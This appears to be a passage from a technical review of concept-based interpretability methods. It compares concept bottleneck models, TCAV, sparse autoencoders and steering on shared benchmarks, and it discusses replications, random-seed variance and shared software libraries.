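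Lower resolution reduced the CBM's concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. Average concept accuracy greatly understates the damage when a label needs many conditions to hold at once.

Checking more rules doesn't always save more work. After a person had checked every rule, the CBM still deferred about 42% of the boards it had deferred at first, because its label predictor had low confidence on boards that break only a few rules. Each of these boards counts against WorkSaved twice, since it adds nothing to coverage and still counts as a full check. But anyone who has checked all 27 rules already knows whether the board is valid, so some of the CBM's fall from 81.9% to 74.5% comes from how WorkSaved counts these boards.

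Most differences between the four architectures are also uncertain, with standard errors of up to 15 points. It is hard to choose a threshold for a 99% target using 200 validation boards, because the target allows only two mistakes. In a few seeds no threshold met the target, and the model scored zero. With a 90% target, every architecture saved over 98% of the work at high resolution before any checks.

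### Bird images with one attribute replaced

Datasets of robots and Sudoku boards can't be used to test a model already trained on birds. To test such models, Bader and colleagues made SUB, a set of 38,400 realistic images of CUB species in which one attribute is wrong for the species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A CBM that has learned to detect crown colour should predict yellow, but one that identifies the blue jay and infers its attributes from the species will predict blue.

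Ordinary image generators have a similar tendency. When Bader and colleagues prompted FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew a normal blue jay. Such generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. The paper's method, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two images from the same noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step it averages the two noise predictions wherever they are similar, and it weakens this link as the images take shape. This pulls the first image towards a yellow crown, and the method then discards the second.

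The filtering was strict.

1. Bader and colleagues kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 trial images.
2. They kept 45 attributes that a vision-language model, InternVL, could identify reliably in real CUB photos.
3. For each pair of species and attribute they generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which InternVL was most confident of the new attribute. They dropped pairs with fewer than 50 suitable images.
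4. Four volunteers checked 40 images per attribute, and the researchers removed attributes and pairs that looked wrong.

This left 768 pairs covering 32 new attributes. In a separate test, the volunteers picked the new attribute from a list of options with 94.0% accuracy. They avoided the old attribute 96.8% of the time.

The CBMs did far worse. An independently trained CBM with 96.7% concept accuracy on CUB detected the new attribute in 40.8% of images, and the joint version in 34.3%. The concept embedding model had the best result at 45.7%, although its accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%. Choosing between these models by their accuracy on CUB would not have picked the one that best detected the new attribute.

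### Are the models below chance?

Bader and colleagues report that every CBM they tested detected the new attribute less often than chance, which they set at 50%. That figure assumes guessing "present" half the time. Most CUB attributes are absent from most birds, so a cautious detector predicts "present" much less often and scores below 50% on this measure even if it responds to the image. As an extreme example, the CBM that trains a separate network for each concept almost never predicted "present", so it detected the new attribute in 0.4% of images and rejected the old one in 100%.

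A fairer test averages the two rates. Someone who guesses "present" with any fixed probability $p$ detects the new attribute with probability $p$ and rejects the old one with probability $1-p$, so the average is always 50%. The averages in the table are calculated here from the published rates; Bader and colleagues do not report them.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Average |
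|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, voted labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Joint CBM, voted labels | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Independent CBM, image-level labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
| Joint CBM, image-level labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Four more CBMs, trained on the annotators' certainty scores, average between 49% and 54%. The claim therefore holds for the two standard CBMs with voted labels but not for the concept embedding model, which is clearly above chance though far below people. An average below 50% means a model predicts the attribute that isn't there more often than the one that is. The independent CBM predicted the old attribute in 48.4% of images and the new one in 40.8%, as you would expect from a model that recognises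 the species and predicts its usual attributes.

The average also changes the conclusion about CUB's labels. Image-level labels lowered the independent CBM's detection rate but raised its rejection of the old attribute by 22 points, so its average rose from below chance to slightly above it. The average is still a rough measure, because the two rates cover somewhat different sets of images and depend on the threshold. Comparing the model's scores for the old and new attributes within each image would avoid both problems.

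The six vision-language models instead chose one option from the attribute's group, or "none", so chance was 9.3% for detecting the new attribute and 90.7% for rejecting the old one. They detected the new attribute in 39% to 47% of images, well above chance, but chose the old one in 18% to 27%, two to three times the chance rate. Their averages across detection and rejection range from 56% to 64%. The bias towards a species' usual appearance is therefore not limited to models trained on CUB's labels, and bottlenecks built on CLIP may inherit it.

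### Drawings, generators and untouched networks

SUB has no results for generated birds with their normal attributes, so it is unclear how much of the drop from CUB comes from the replaced attribute and how much from the look of FLUX's images. People had no trouble with the images, but networks can be affected by details that people ignore. The generator also sometimes changed more than the target attribute. Only 27 of the 33 species were recognisable in more than half of the images that volunteers checked, so when a CBM reports the "wrong" crown on a blue jay, the image may no longer clearly show a blue jay. Testing on a few thousand unaltered birds from the same generator would settle much of this.

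The same question arises for post-hoc methods when an analyst generates the concept examples. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) tests this by comparing CAVs from generated images with CAVs from real ones and checking whether the resulting explanations change.

Programs that draw robots or Sudoku boards avoid such artefacts but simplify the task. A robot's type depends on a weighted sum of clearly defined parts, unlike most medical diagnoses. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their accuracies and savings may be higher than real tasks would allow, and they intend the benchmarks for diagnosing models, not for ranking them. They argue that the benchmarks are relevant because similar mechanisms should operate in real tasks. For example, if a document is acceptable only when every section is complete, small detection errors should add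 up as they do on a Sudoku board. This argument is plausible for how errors combine, but weaker for a result such as the concept embedding model's lead after full checking, which depends on how one label predictor handled one kind of board.

None of these three benchmarks tests a method like TCAV, which is the larger gap for comparing the two families. Skirzyński and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the robots but used only its accuracy. Post-hoc methods have their own generated datasets. The main one is Elements, which Nicolson and colleagues designed to test whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses the concept, and how it represents concepts that occur together. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses a dataset of geometric shapes with ten concepts and exact outlines of each. *CENDRe* (2026) plants known patterns in time series and also treats the absence of a pattern as a concept,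 since a network can learn from a pattern's presence or absence.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) comes closest to a causal test of an unmodified model. It generates images in which a feature, such as red instead of green, predicts the label to a chosen degree, then compares the method's importance scores with the feature's measured effect. For two of the eight feature pairs, the names the researchers expected to matter, such as "striped" and "solid", were not significant, and the researchers replaced them with higher-ranked names, such as "bars" and "cube". Changing the names after seeing the scores makes agreement easier to find, so a benchmark should fix its concept names in advance.

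The robot data could already test both post-hoc and explainable-by-design methods. An analyst could fit a CAV for pointy feet in the ordinary network, redraw each robot with the other kind of foot, and check whether TCAV's sensitivity has the same sign as the measured change in the Glorp score. The same image pairs could test a CBM, as CEBaB's review pairs could.

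## Direct comparisons of post-hoc and by-design methods

A few studies have run post-hoc and by-design methods, or methods that borrow from both, on the same data. None kept all other conditions the same, and the remaining differences often explain part of the results.

### Linear probes against bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same knee x-rays and bird photos as their CBMs, but without the concept loss. They then fitted linear probes, linear models that predict a concept from a layer's activations, and compared the probes' predictions with the CBMs' concept predictions.

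| Source of the concept predictions | Knee x-rays, root mean square error | CUB, share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Linear probes on an ordinary network | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| Linear probes on a self-explaining network | 0.676 | not run |

On the x-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the CBMs and 0.72 for the probes on the ordinary network. On CUB, the F1 scores were 0.92 and 0.77. A footnote in the same paper gives the CBMs' correlation as 0.87 or higher, but 0.84 fits the errors better. Koh and colleagues scaled each x-ray concept to a variance of 1, so the CBMs' error of 0.53 implies a correlation of about $\sqrt{1 - 0.53^2} = 0.85$, and the probes' error of 0.68 implies about 0.73.

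The self-explaining network, a by-design model that learns its own unnamed concepts, did no better than the ordinary network. This suggests that the CBMs' advantage came from their concept labels rather than from their interpretable architecture.

Both methods used the same images and concept labels, and similar architectures. But the labels helped train most of a CBM's weights, whereas for the ordinary network they were used only to train the probe. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues tried a probe after every block of the network and reported the best result, but on CUB they probed only one layer.

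The CUB gap is probably weak evidence about what the ordinary network had learned. With voted labels, looking up the attributes of the network's predicted species gives every concept correctly for the 82.5% of photos that the network classifies correctly. For the other photos, this method is wrong only on attributes that differ between the predicted and true species. If attributes are present about one time in ten, two random species differ on at most 18% of them, so the overall concept error would be about 3%, the same as the CBMs'. The x-rays are better evidence because knees with the same grade can have different concept values, but the ordinary network may still encode the concepts in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

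Koh and colleagues say that post-hoc explanation needs accurate probes, but that accurate probes aren't enough. An explanation based on joint space narrowing is unfounded if no probe can predict that concept. Even when a probe can, the network's later layers may not use the concept, and Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to test this by editing one concept alone. TCAV only partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't give the grade that the network would predict if the joint space were normal.

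### Interventions on an ordinary network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a way to intervene on a network that has no bottleneck.

1. Train a probe $q$ on a small concept-labelled set to predict the concepts from the activations $z$ at some layer.
2. Take the user's corrections, fill in the probe's own predictions for all other concepts, and call the result $c'$. Then search for new activations that make the probe agree with $c'$ while staying close to the old ones:

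$$\min_{z'} \ \lambda\, L_C\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

3. Run the remaining layers on $z'$ to get the new prediction.

Here $L_C$ penalises disagreement with $c'$, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as the average drop in its loss after such a correction. It is the negative of Verghese and colleagues' harm measure $\eta$, averaged over corrections.

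An optional fine-tuning step trains the network to respond better to concept edits. It sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, edits the activations to match, and trains the later layers to predict the label from the edited activations. The earlier layers and the probe stay fixed.

| Dataset | Interventions on the ordinary network | Fine-tuned network compared with a joint CBM | Interventions on a post-hoc CBM |
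|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | Help, but much less than in the CBM | About equal | Help |
| Synthetic, 30 of 120 concepts listed | Help | Better | Hurt |
| AwA2 | Help | Better | Help |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest x-rays) | Don't help | Better | Little effect, or hurt |

On CUB, fine-tuning made interventions considerably more effective, but the fine-tuned network was noticeably less accurate than the original before any intervention. The CBM did very well on CUB, as expected given the dataset's voted concept labels.

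Laguna and colleagues kept the architectures as similar as possible and repeated every experiment ten times. But the CBM had concept labels for its whole training set, while the other methods had them only for a validation set, which was a third of that size for the synthetic data and AwA2 and an eighth for the chest x-rays. This makes the fine-tuned network's lead on the x-rays more impressive. Laguna and colleagues also left $\lambda$ untuned and used linear probes in the main experiments, although nonlinear probes made interventions more effective.

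This only partly answers Koh and colleagues' objection, because it supplies a procedure for editing the activations but doesn't guarantee that only one concept changes. The search holds the other concepts steady only as far as the probe can detect them, and an attribute without a probe can change. The edited activations may also be unlike anything the network normally produces. On the synthetic data, many edited activations fell outside the normal range at $\lambda = 0.4$, and the main experiments used 0.8. The results also depend on the distance function. With cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, interventions on the ordinary AwA2 network slightly lowered its AUC.

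On the chest x-rays, the ordinary network didn't benefit from corrections. It may make little use of the listed findings, or the edit may have missed the part of the activations it does use. Fine-tuning makes the network respond to corrections, but it replaces the output layers, so a hospital that wants to understand its existing classifier would be intervening on a different one.

A gain in accuracy is also weak evidence that the original network used the concepts. On AwA2, the true attributes identify the species, so editing a photo's activations until the probe detects every attribute of a zebra probably makes them similar to the activations of real zebra photos. In the chest x-ray task, the label is whether the image shows any finding and the concepts are mostly the findings, so a doctor who can correct all the concepts already knows the label.

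### One vocabulary for every bottleneck

Debole and colleagues compared an ordinary CBM with four bottlenecks whose concept labels or scores come from vision-language models. Every model used the same list of concepts, taken from the human annotations. The tasks were to detect a red pill in generated scenes (Shapes3d, 42 concepts), predict a face's gender label (CelebA, 39 concepts) and identify bird species (CUB, 112 concepts).

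| Model | Shapes3d, label F1 | Concept AUC | CelebA, label F1 | Concept AUC | CUB, label F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CBM, labels from LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

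They conclude that a bottleneck can predict labels well from poor concepts. The clearest case is the label-free CBM, which comes within 0.03 of the ordinary CBM's label F1 on Shapes3d and within 0.01 on CUB, despite far lower concept scores. On CelebA, all four alternatives match or beat the CBM on labels but score lower on concepts. This fits the earlier finding that even random concept lists can carry a lot of information about the label.

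The concept scores look odd, though. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. An average of 0.17 would mean that the detectors usually score images without a concept higher than images with it, so reversing their scores would make them quite good. One explanation is that the column contains areas under the precision-recall curve, which behave like average precision. Guessing would then score about 0.12, because each Shapes3d image has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts, and 0.17 would be an ordinary weak result. The paper doesn't comment on the low values. The code is public, so anyone who wants to reuse the numbers should recompute them first.

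It's harder to say what caused the gap, because the backbones differed. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the human-labelled CBM fine-tuned part of a ResNet-18, while LaBo, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM used a frozen CLIP. On CUB, every model except LaBo started from a ResNet-18 already trained on bird images, which probably explains LaBo's 0.27. Debole and colleagues also chose the training settings by label F1 rather than concept quality.

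The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because they share a backbone and differ mainly in the source of their labels. Replacing human labels with labels from LLaVA, a vision-language model, lowered the concept score on all three datasets. But the prompt included the image's class before asking about each concept. On CelebA, this meant LLaVA was given the person's assigned gender before being asked whether they wore lipstick, so its answers could reflect the class as much as the photo. The model trained on LLaVA's labels also had a leakage score of 0.99 out of 1 on CelebA, against 0.41 for the human-labelled CBM. A prompt without the class name would give a fairer estimate of how well such labels work.

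Gong and colleagues compared methods on the same CLIP backbone, but each bottleneck had its own concepts. Across 11 image datasets, their post-hoc CBM averaged 86.97% accuracy, LaBo 85.72% and an uninterpretable linear classifier 87.38%. The table compares only task accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the concepts are right. Aysel and colleagues found that the post-hoc CBM they examined on CUB often gave the most importance to an attribute missing from the photo.

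### Shared concepts in language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), the largest comparison on language models, covers post-hoc methods, prompting and fine-tuning, but no CBM. It tests each method on 500 concepts with two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. The first task is to detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second is to steer the model, which means making it include the concept in its answers. Steering is the closest equivalent here to an intervention.

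Several of the methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Position* (2025) points out that a CBM's concepts are fixed before training, whereas an SAE learns its own. A language model then names the SAE's concepts.

The steering score runs from 0 to 2. It is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings of the output for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero.

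| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

The linear probe is nearly the best detector and one of the worst at steering, which supports Koh and colleagues' point that accurate probes aren't sufficient. The difference in means detects concepts equally well but steers more than twice as well. It is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average activation of texts without it. A probe's direction best separates the two groups, and part of it may only cancel out noise. A CAV is also a classifier's direction, so an accurate CAV may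 be a poor guide to the effect of changing the concept.

ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Among the methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1 comes close to the performance of prompting and fine-tuning.

The supervised methods used the same 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately and chose a steering strength for each concept. The detection task is flawed because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contain the concept and Gemma wrote those that don't, so a detector can do well partly by recognising which model wrote a text. The test set adds harder negatives from GPT-4o-mini, but a detector that just counts words still scores 0.914. "Prompting" in this task means asking another language model about the text, which gives no information about Gemma's activations.

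The concept list came from the SAE's own feature names, but it does not necessarily favour SAEs because the names are generated automatically and are sometimes wrong. Using the labelled texts to choose a feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this underestimates SAEs. They matched features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also reproduced the poor scores when they chose features at random and kept the original names.

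The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues started from a concept and needed a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop every concept without a good match, and most of their filters also favoured tags with many examples or features likely to affect the output. Their LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not from the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on the original names, so the tags are probably easier and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. A fair comparison would run every method on one list of concepts fixed in advance and count a missing feature as a failure.

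Other studies also compare methods on shared concepts, but find smaller differences. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests dictionaries of features on 113 yes-or-no text tasks, using only the best one or five features for each task. Its own method performs about as well as the strongest SAEs. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes on raw activations detect laughter, emotion and accent with an AUC above 0.99 by layer 8, and probes on SAE features closely match them from that layer onward. These scores are too high to rank the two. The test may also be too easy, because the laughter and neutral clips come from different collections and two of the accents have only one speaker each.

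### Where the rankings agree and where they flip

The studies agree most about the effects of training. Networks trained on human concept labels throughout usually predicted those concepts at least as well as linear probes on ordinary networks. Among methods that edit activations or concept values, those trained for interventions generally responded best to them. This was true of independent CBMs, Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuned networks, and ReFT-r1.

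The choice of metric can change which of two models ranks higher. The table compares Laguna and colleagues' ordinary network, fitted with linear probes, and their CBM before any intervention. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| Dataset | Model | Concept AUC | Concept precision-recall area | Concept Brier score (lower is better) | Label AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
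| Synthetic, complete concepts | Ordinary network | 0.716 | 0.710 | 0.208 | 0.686 |
| | CBM | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.196 | 0.713 |
| AwA2 | Ordinary network | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.027 | 0.996 |
| | CBM | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.025 | 0.988 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Ordinary network | 0.743 | 0.170 | 0.046 | 0.789 |
| | CBM | 0.744 | 0.224 | 0.053 | 0.765 |

On the chest x-rays, the two tie on concept AUC. The CBM has the better precision-recall area, while the ordinary network has the better Brier score and predicts the label better. Most findings are rare in these images, and the precision-recall area is more sensitive than AUC to false alarms on rare concepts. The ordinary network's better Brier score may be partly due to the evaluation, because Laguna and colleagues fitted new probes to it for this table, which tends to give well-calibrated probabilities.

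The number of concept labels matters just as much. With complete concepts and the full synthetic training set, the CBM responded to interventions about as well as the fine-tuned network. Laguna and colleagues then reduced the concept-labelled set to as little as 0.5% of its size, or about 50 examples, and trained another CBM on the same examples. The fine-tuned network's response to interventions fell only slightly and was better than the CBM's. The two models had the same concept labels but not the same images, because the fine-tuned network had first learned the task from 30,000 examples. The post-hoc CBM is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same trained network, and its response to interventions also dropped considerably.

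A by-design method can have the advantage when images are scarce and concept labels are easy to obtain. On the knee x-rays, a sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the images to match the ordinary network's error. But each of those images had ten concept labels as well as the grade, so the CBM used about 2.75 times as many labels. There was no such reduction in images on CUB, where the ordinary network and the joint CBM were more accurate than the other CBMs at every training size.

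Changing the test images can also reverse the ranking. Koh and colleagues pasted CUB's birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background during training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network, which had been more accurate than the joint CBM on the original photos, had a species error of 62.7%, against 48.2% for the CBM. The background was a less useful shortcut for predicting concepts because each attribute belongs to several species and so appeared against several backgrounds.

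## Replications, random seeds and shared software

Most results on concept methods come from teams running their own code, often to support their own method. Other researchers can check these results in three ways.

- A rerun uses the original code and data. It confirms that the published code produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any bug in the code and any flaw in the data.
- A reimplementation uses the same data and new code, written from the paper's description. It can expose a bug, and it can fail because the paper omits a setting that matters.
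- A new-data test checks whether the conclusion holds for other images, texts or networks.

Rerunning a standard CBM on CUB's voted labels should again give concept accuracy above 95%. But only tests on new images, such as SUB's blue jays with yellow crowns, showed that this accuracy does not guarantee that a model will recognize the same concepts elsewhere.

### A replication of post-hoc CBMs

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues combined all three approaches in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They kept the original scripts for loading concept images and training CAVs, wrote code that the original release lacked, and added two audio tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had promised to release code for all their experiments, but their repository is marked as a work in progress.

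The replication supported two of the three claims it tested: that a post-hoc CBM preserves the original network's performance, and that it doesn't need a labelled concept dataset. But the plain version lost a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the original paper, so the first claim describes the hybrid version more accurately.

The third claim, that users can repair a post-hoc CBM by editing its concept weights, did not replicate. If most beds in the training photos have a dog on them, a model may treat "dog" as evidence for "bed" and make mistakes on beds without dogs. Pruning removes that concept's weight. On MetaShift, a photo collection suited to this kind of mismatch between training and test images, pruning changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and pruning then rescaling the remaining weights gave 86.38%.

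In the user study, pruning concepts lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3% when participants chose which to remove, to 74.1% when the choice was random, and to 74.7% when a greedy algorithm chose. Participants were faster than the algorithm (36.6 seconds against 52.5), but their choices were no better than random ones.

The result on MetaShift may be flat because pruning does not work, or because the model hardly used the misleading concept, leaving little to repair. Comparing the unedited model's accuracy on beds with and without dogs would distinguish these explanations.

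For the audio tasks, Midavaine and colleagues used AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP that also handles sound. Concepts came either from text or from CAVs.

| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.3% | 67.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM, concepts from text | 55.8% | 28.0% |
| Hybrid version, concepts from text | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CAVs | 41.1% | 40.0% |
| Hybrid version, CAVs | 46.2% | 41.0% |

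Midavaine and colleagues count these results as support for the original claims, but only the text concepts on UrbanSound8K come close to the original model's accuracy. On ESC-50, every version loses at least 26 points. The hybrid results there are suspicious because the hybrid also predicts the label directly from the backbone's features, which should recover most of the lost accuracy even if the concepts are poor. A problem in training the hybrid seems a more likely cause than a limit of audio concepts.

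The replication also had a useful by-product. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite it as evidence that a post-hoc CBM with random concept vectors can be accurate, and they show why fairly few random vectors may be enough. Suppose a backbone outputs $d$ numbers per image, but these always lie in a subspace with only $m$ dimensions. Each activation vector is then $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ has $m$ entries. A matrix $P$ of $K$ random concept vectors gives the scores $c = Pa$. If $K \ge m$, the label predictor can recover the activations exactly:

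$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square. It can then apply the original classifier.

The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues guarantees a lossless bottleneck only when there are as many concepts as features. If a backbone's 512-feature activations lay in a 60-dimensional subspace, 60 random concepts would be enough. Real activations fit such a subspace only approximately, so some loss remains.

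### Replications of other bottleneck models

In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) replicated a method that Rao and colleagues published in 2024. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features to discover recurring patterns, then names each pattern automatically. Byrman and colleagues reproduced the core ideas, but not to the extent presented in the original paper. Many active neurons didn't match their assigned names, so the explanations built from those names weren't faithful. Comparing only accuracies would not have revealed this. Byrman and colleagues also proposed a better way to match names to neurons. Participants in a user study found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable, though accuracy fell slightly.

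*Result Replication of Vision-Language-Guided Concept Bottleneck Model*, by georgong, is a third-party copy of the VLG-CBM code. Researchers can use it to check the published numbers, but it builds on the original repository, so it isn't independent of the original implementation.

Concept embedding models have come closer to being tested on new data. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used them as a baseline for a new model. With all 112 CUB concepts, species accuracy was 70.5% for the concept embedding model and 69.6% for a hard CBM. With only 22 concepts, the figures were 64.8% and 47.9%, and on AwA2 with 9 concepts they were 91.9% and 68.2%. On these datasets, the advantage of concept vectors therefore comes almost entirely when the concept list is incomplete.

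The 47.9% is also close to the 47.6% that Espinosa Zarlenga reported for an independent CBM on 22 CUB concepts. The two papers also report a similar effect for $L_{int}$, the loss term that trains a model to predict well after full correction. Marcou and colleagues gave their model 500 extra units without concept labels. Correcting concepts left its accuracy almost unchanged when it was trained without $L_{int}$, but helped a great deal when the term was included. This extends Espinosa Zarlenga's finding to another architecture, but Espinosa Zarlenga is an author of both papers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match between separate groups would be.

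### How far results move between runs

A random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Marcou and colleagues trained every model with three seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three runs for some of their models.

| Model | Species accuracy, 112 concepts | Species accuracy, 22 concepts | Concept AUC, 22 concepts |
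|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 68.60 ± 0.44 | 64.77 ± 0.15 | not applicable |
| Hard CBM | 69.63 ± 0.90 | 47.87 ± 1.00 | 97.00 ± 0.17 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.50 ± 0.36 | 64.77 ± 1.71 | 97.13 ± 0.15 |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 71.80 ± 0.70 | 68.20 ± 0.69 | 97.53 ± 0.12 |

Concept AUC hardly moves between runs, while species accuracy can move by a point or two. The standard deviations also look more reassuring than they are, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$ is

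$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With three runs, $t$ is 4.30, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way. For the concept embedding model with 22 concepts, the interval runs from 60.5% to 69.0%, which includes the new model's 68.2%. In a t-test, that 3.4-point gap is just significant at the 5% level if the two models have equal variance, and just misses significance if they don't. The 20-point gap to the hard CBM is significant under either assumption. With ten runs, which Laguna and colleagues and Skirzyński and colleagues used for their main experiments, the interval would extend only 0.7 standard deviations each way.

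In the first row, the black-box baseline's accuracy is 3.8 points lower in the 22-concept column. Seeds can't explain this drop, which is many times the standard deviation. The shorter concept list shouldn't matter either, because the baseline uses no concepts. Something else in the training or evaluation must differ between the two columns, and averaging over seeds doesn't correct for it.

CAVs vary for another reason: each one depends on the example images that the analyst happens to pick. The simplest kind of CAV, the difference in means, makes the size of the effect easy to estimate. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the true means of activations with and without the concept, and let $T$ be the total variance of the activations within each group. If an analyst trains two CAVs, each from fresh samples of $N$ images per group, their cosine similarity will be roughly

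$$\frac{D}{D + 2T/N}$$

If $D$ is a tenth of $T$, this gives 0.71 for 50 images per group and 0.96 for 500. Many CAVs are trained on 50 to 100 images per group, so two analysts could get noticeably different directions from the same image collection. The ratio of $D$ to $T$ is invented, and CAVs from linear classifiers behave somewhat differently. Measuring the real figure takes little extra computation, because TCAV's significance test already trains each CAV up to 500 times. Analysts would only need to report the average cosine between those CAVs along with the spread of the TCAV scores. When the CAVs share the same positive images, as in TCAV, the cosine measures only the effect of changing the negative images.

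Metrics add their own variation, as with the oracle impurity score, whose repeated evaluations differed too much to separate leaky CBMs from others.

Separate runs can also be used to test the concepts. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* trains several CBMs with the same concept list, then connects the concept predictor of one to the label predictor of another. If "hooked bill" means the same thing in both, accuracy should stay about the same. If one model encodes extra information in the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, another model's label predictor can't decode it, and accuracy will drop. However, two runs that both infer leg colour from the head will still pass, and two models that encode no extra information may fail if they output logits on different scales.

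### Dependence on outside models

Label-free CBMs vary with the language model that generates their concepts, and fixing a random seed does not control this variation. GPT-3 generated the original concept lists, and OpenAI has since retired it. A saved list is enough to rerun the published tasks, but applying the method to a new dataset now requires a different language model, which may generate different concepts.

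Results also depend on the choice of vision-language model. Schmalwasser and colleagues got very different concept accuracies with labels from CLIP and from Grounding DINO. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* lists the lack of systematic studies of backbones and vision-language models among the field's main problems. Researchers can at least download and keep the weights of CLIP or Grounding DINO. A model that is available only through a company's servers can change or disappear, leaving researchers with only the outputs they saved.

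### Shared tools

Shared software removes some accidental differences, because every method uses the same data and metric. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues keep the code for three papers on concept embedding models in one repository. PyC (PyTorch Concepts), by Barbiero, De Felice and Espinosa Zarlenga (2025), is a more general library. Programmers can use it to assemble a model from individual layers and interventions, define a probabilistic or causal model over concepts, or load a ready-made concept model with one line of code. Common modules supply datasets, losses and metrics.

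Conceptarium, which runs on top of PyC, is the part meant for benchmarking. A user describes an experiment in a configuration file, and Conceptarium runs it on the whole set of models and datasets and logs the results. The file also makes the experiment easier to rerun, because it records the settings. PyC 1.0 is still an alpha release, and its developers warn that the interface for probabilistic models may change, so a paper that uses PyC needs to give the exact version. PyC's overview describes how to build interpretable models but lists no tools for explaining an already trained network.

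Skirzyński and colleagues distribute their robot and Sudoku tasks as a Python package, *Concept Benchmark*. The robots come as images or text, and the Sudoku boards as images or tables of digits. Scripts generate the data, train a CBM and an ordinary network, and measure accuracy as a simulated user corrects concepts. Researchers can hide a share of the concept labels, add an error-prone expert or constrain the signs of the concept weights. Label-free CBMs are the only methods in the package that are close to post-hoc ones. Two of the options for simulating users depend on an outside model, Google's Gemini.

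The package's documentation gives expected results for particular seeds so that users can check their installation. With seed 1014 and the longer robot concept list, the CBM should go from 78.1% to 92.1% after one correction per robot and 94.4% after three. These aren't the paper's results, because the default rule uses three features and the paper's main rule uses eight. To reproduce the paper, users have to set the paper's rule themselves. The documentation also describes Glorps as robots with knees, although the default rule gives knees a negative weight, so they count against being a Glorp.

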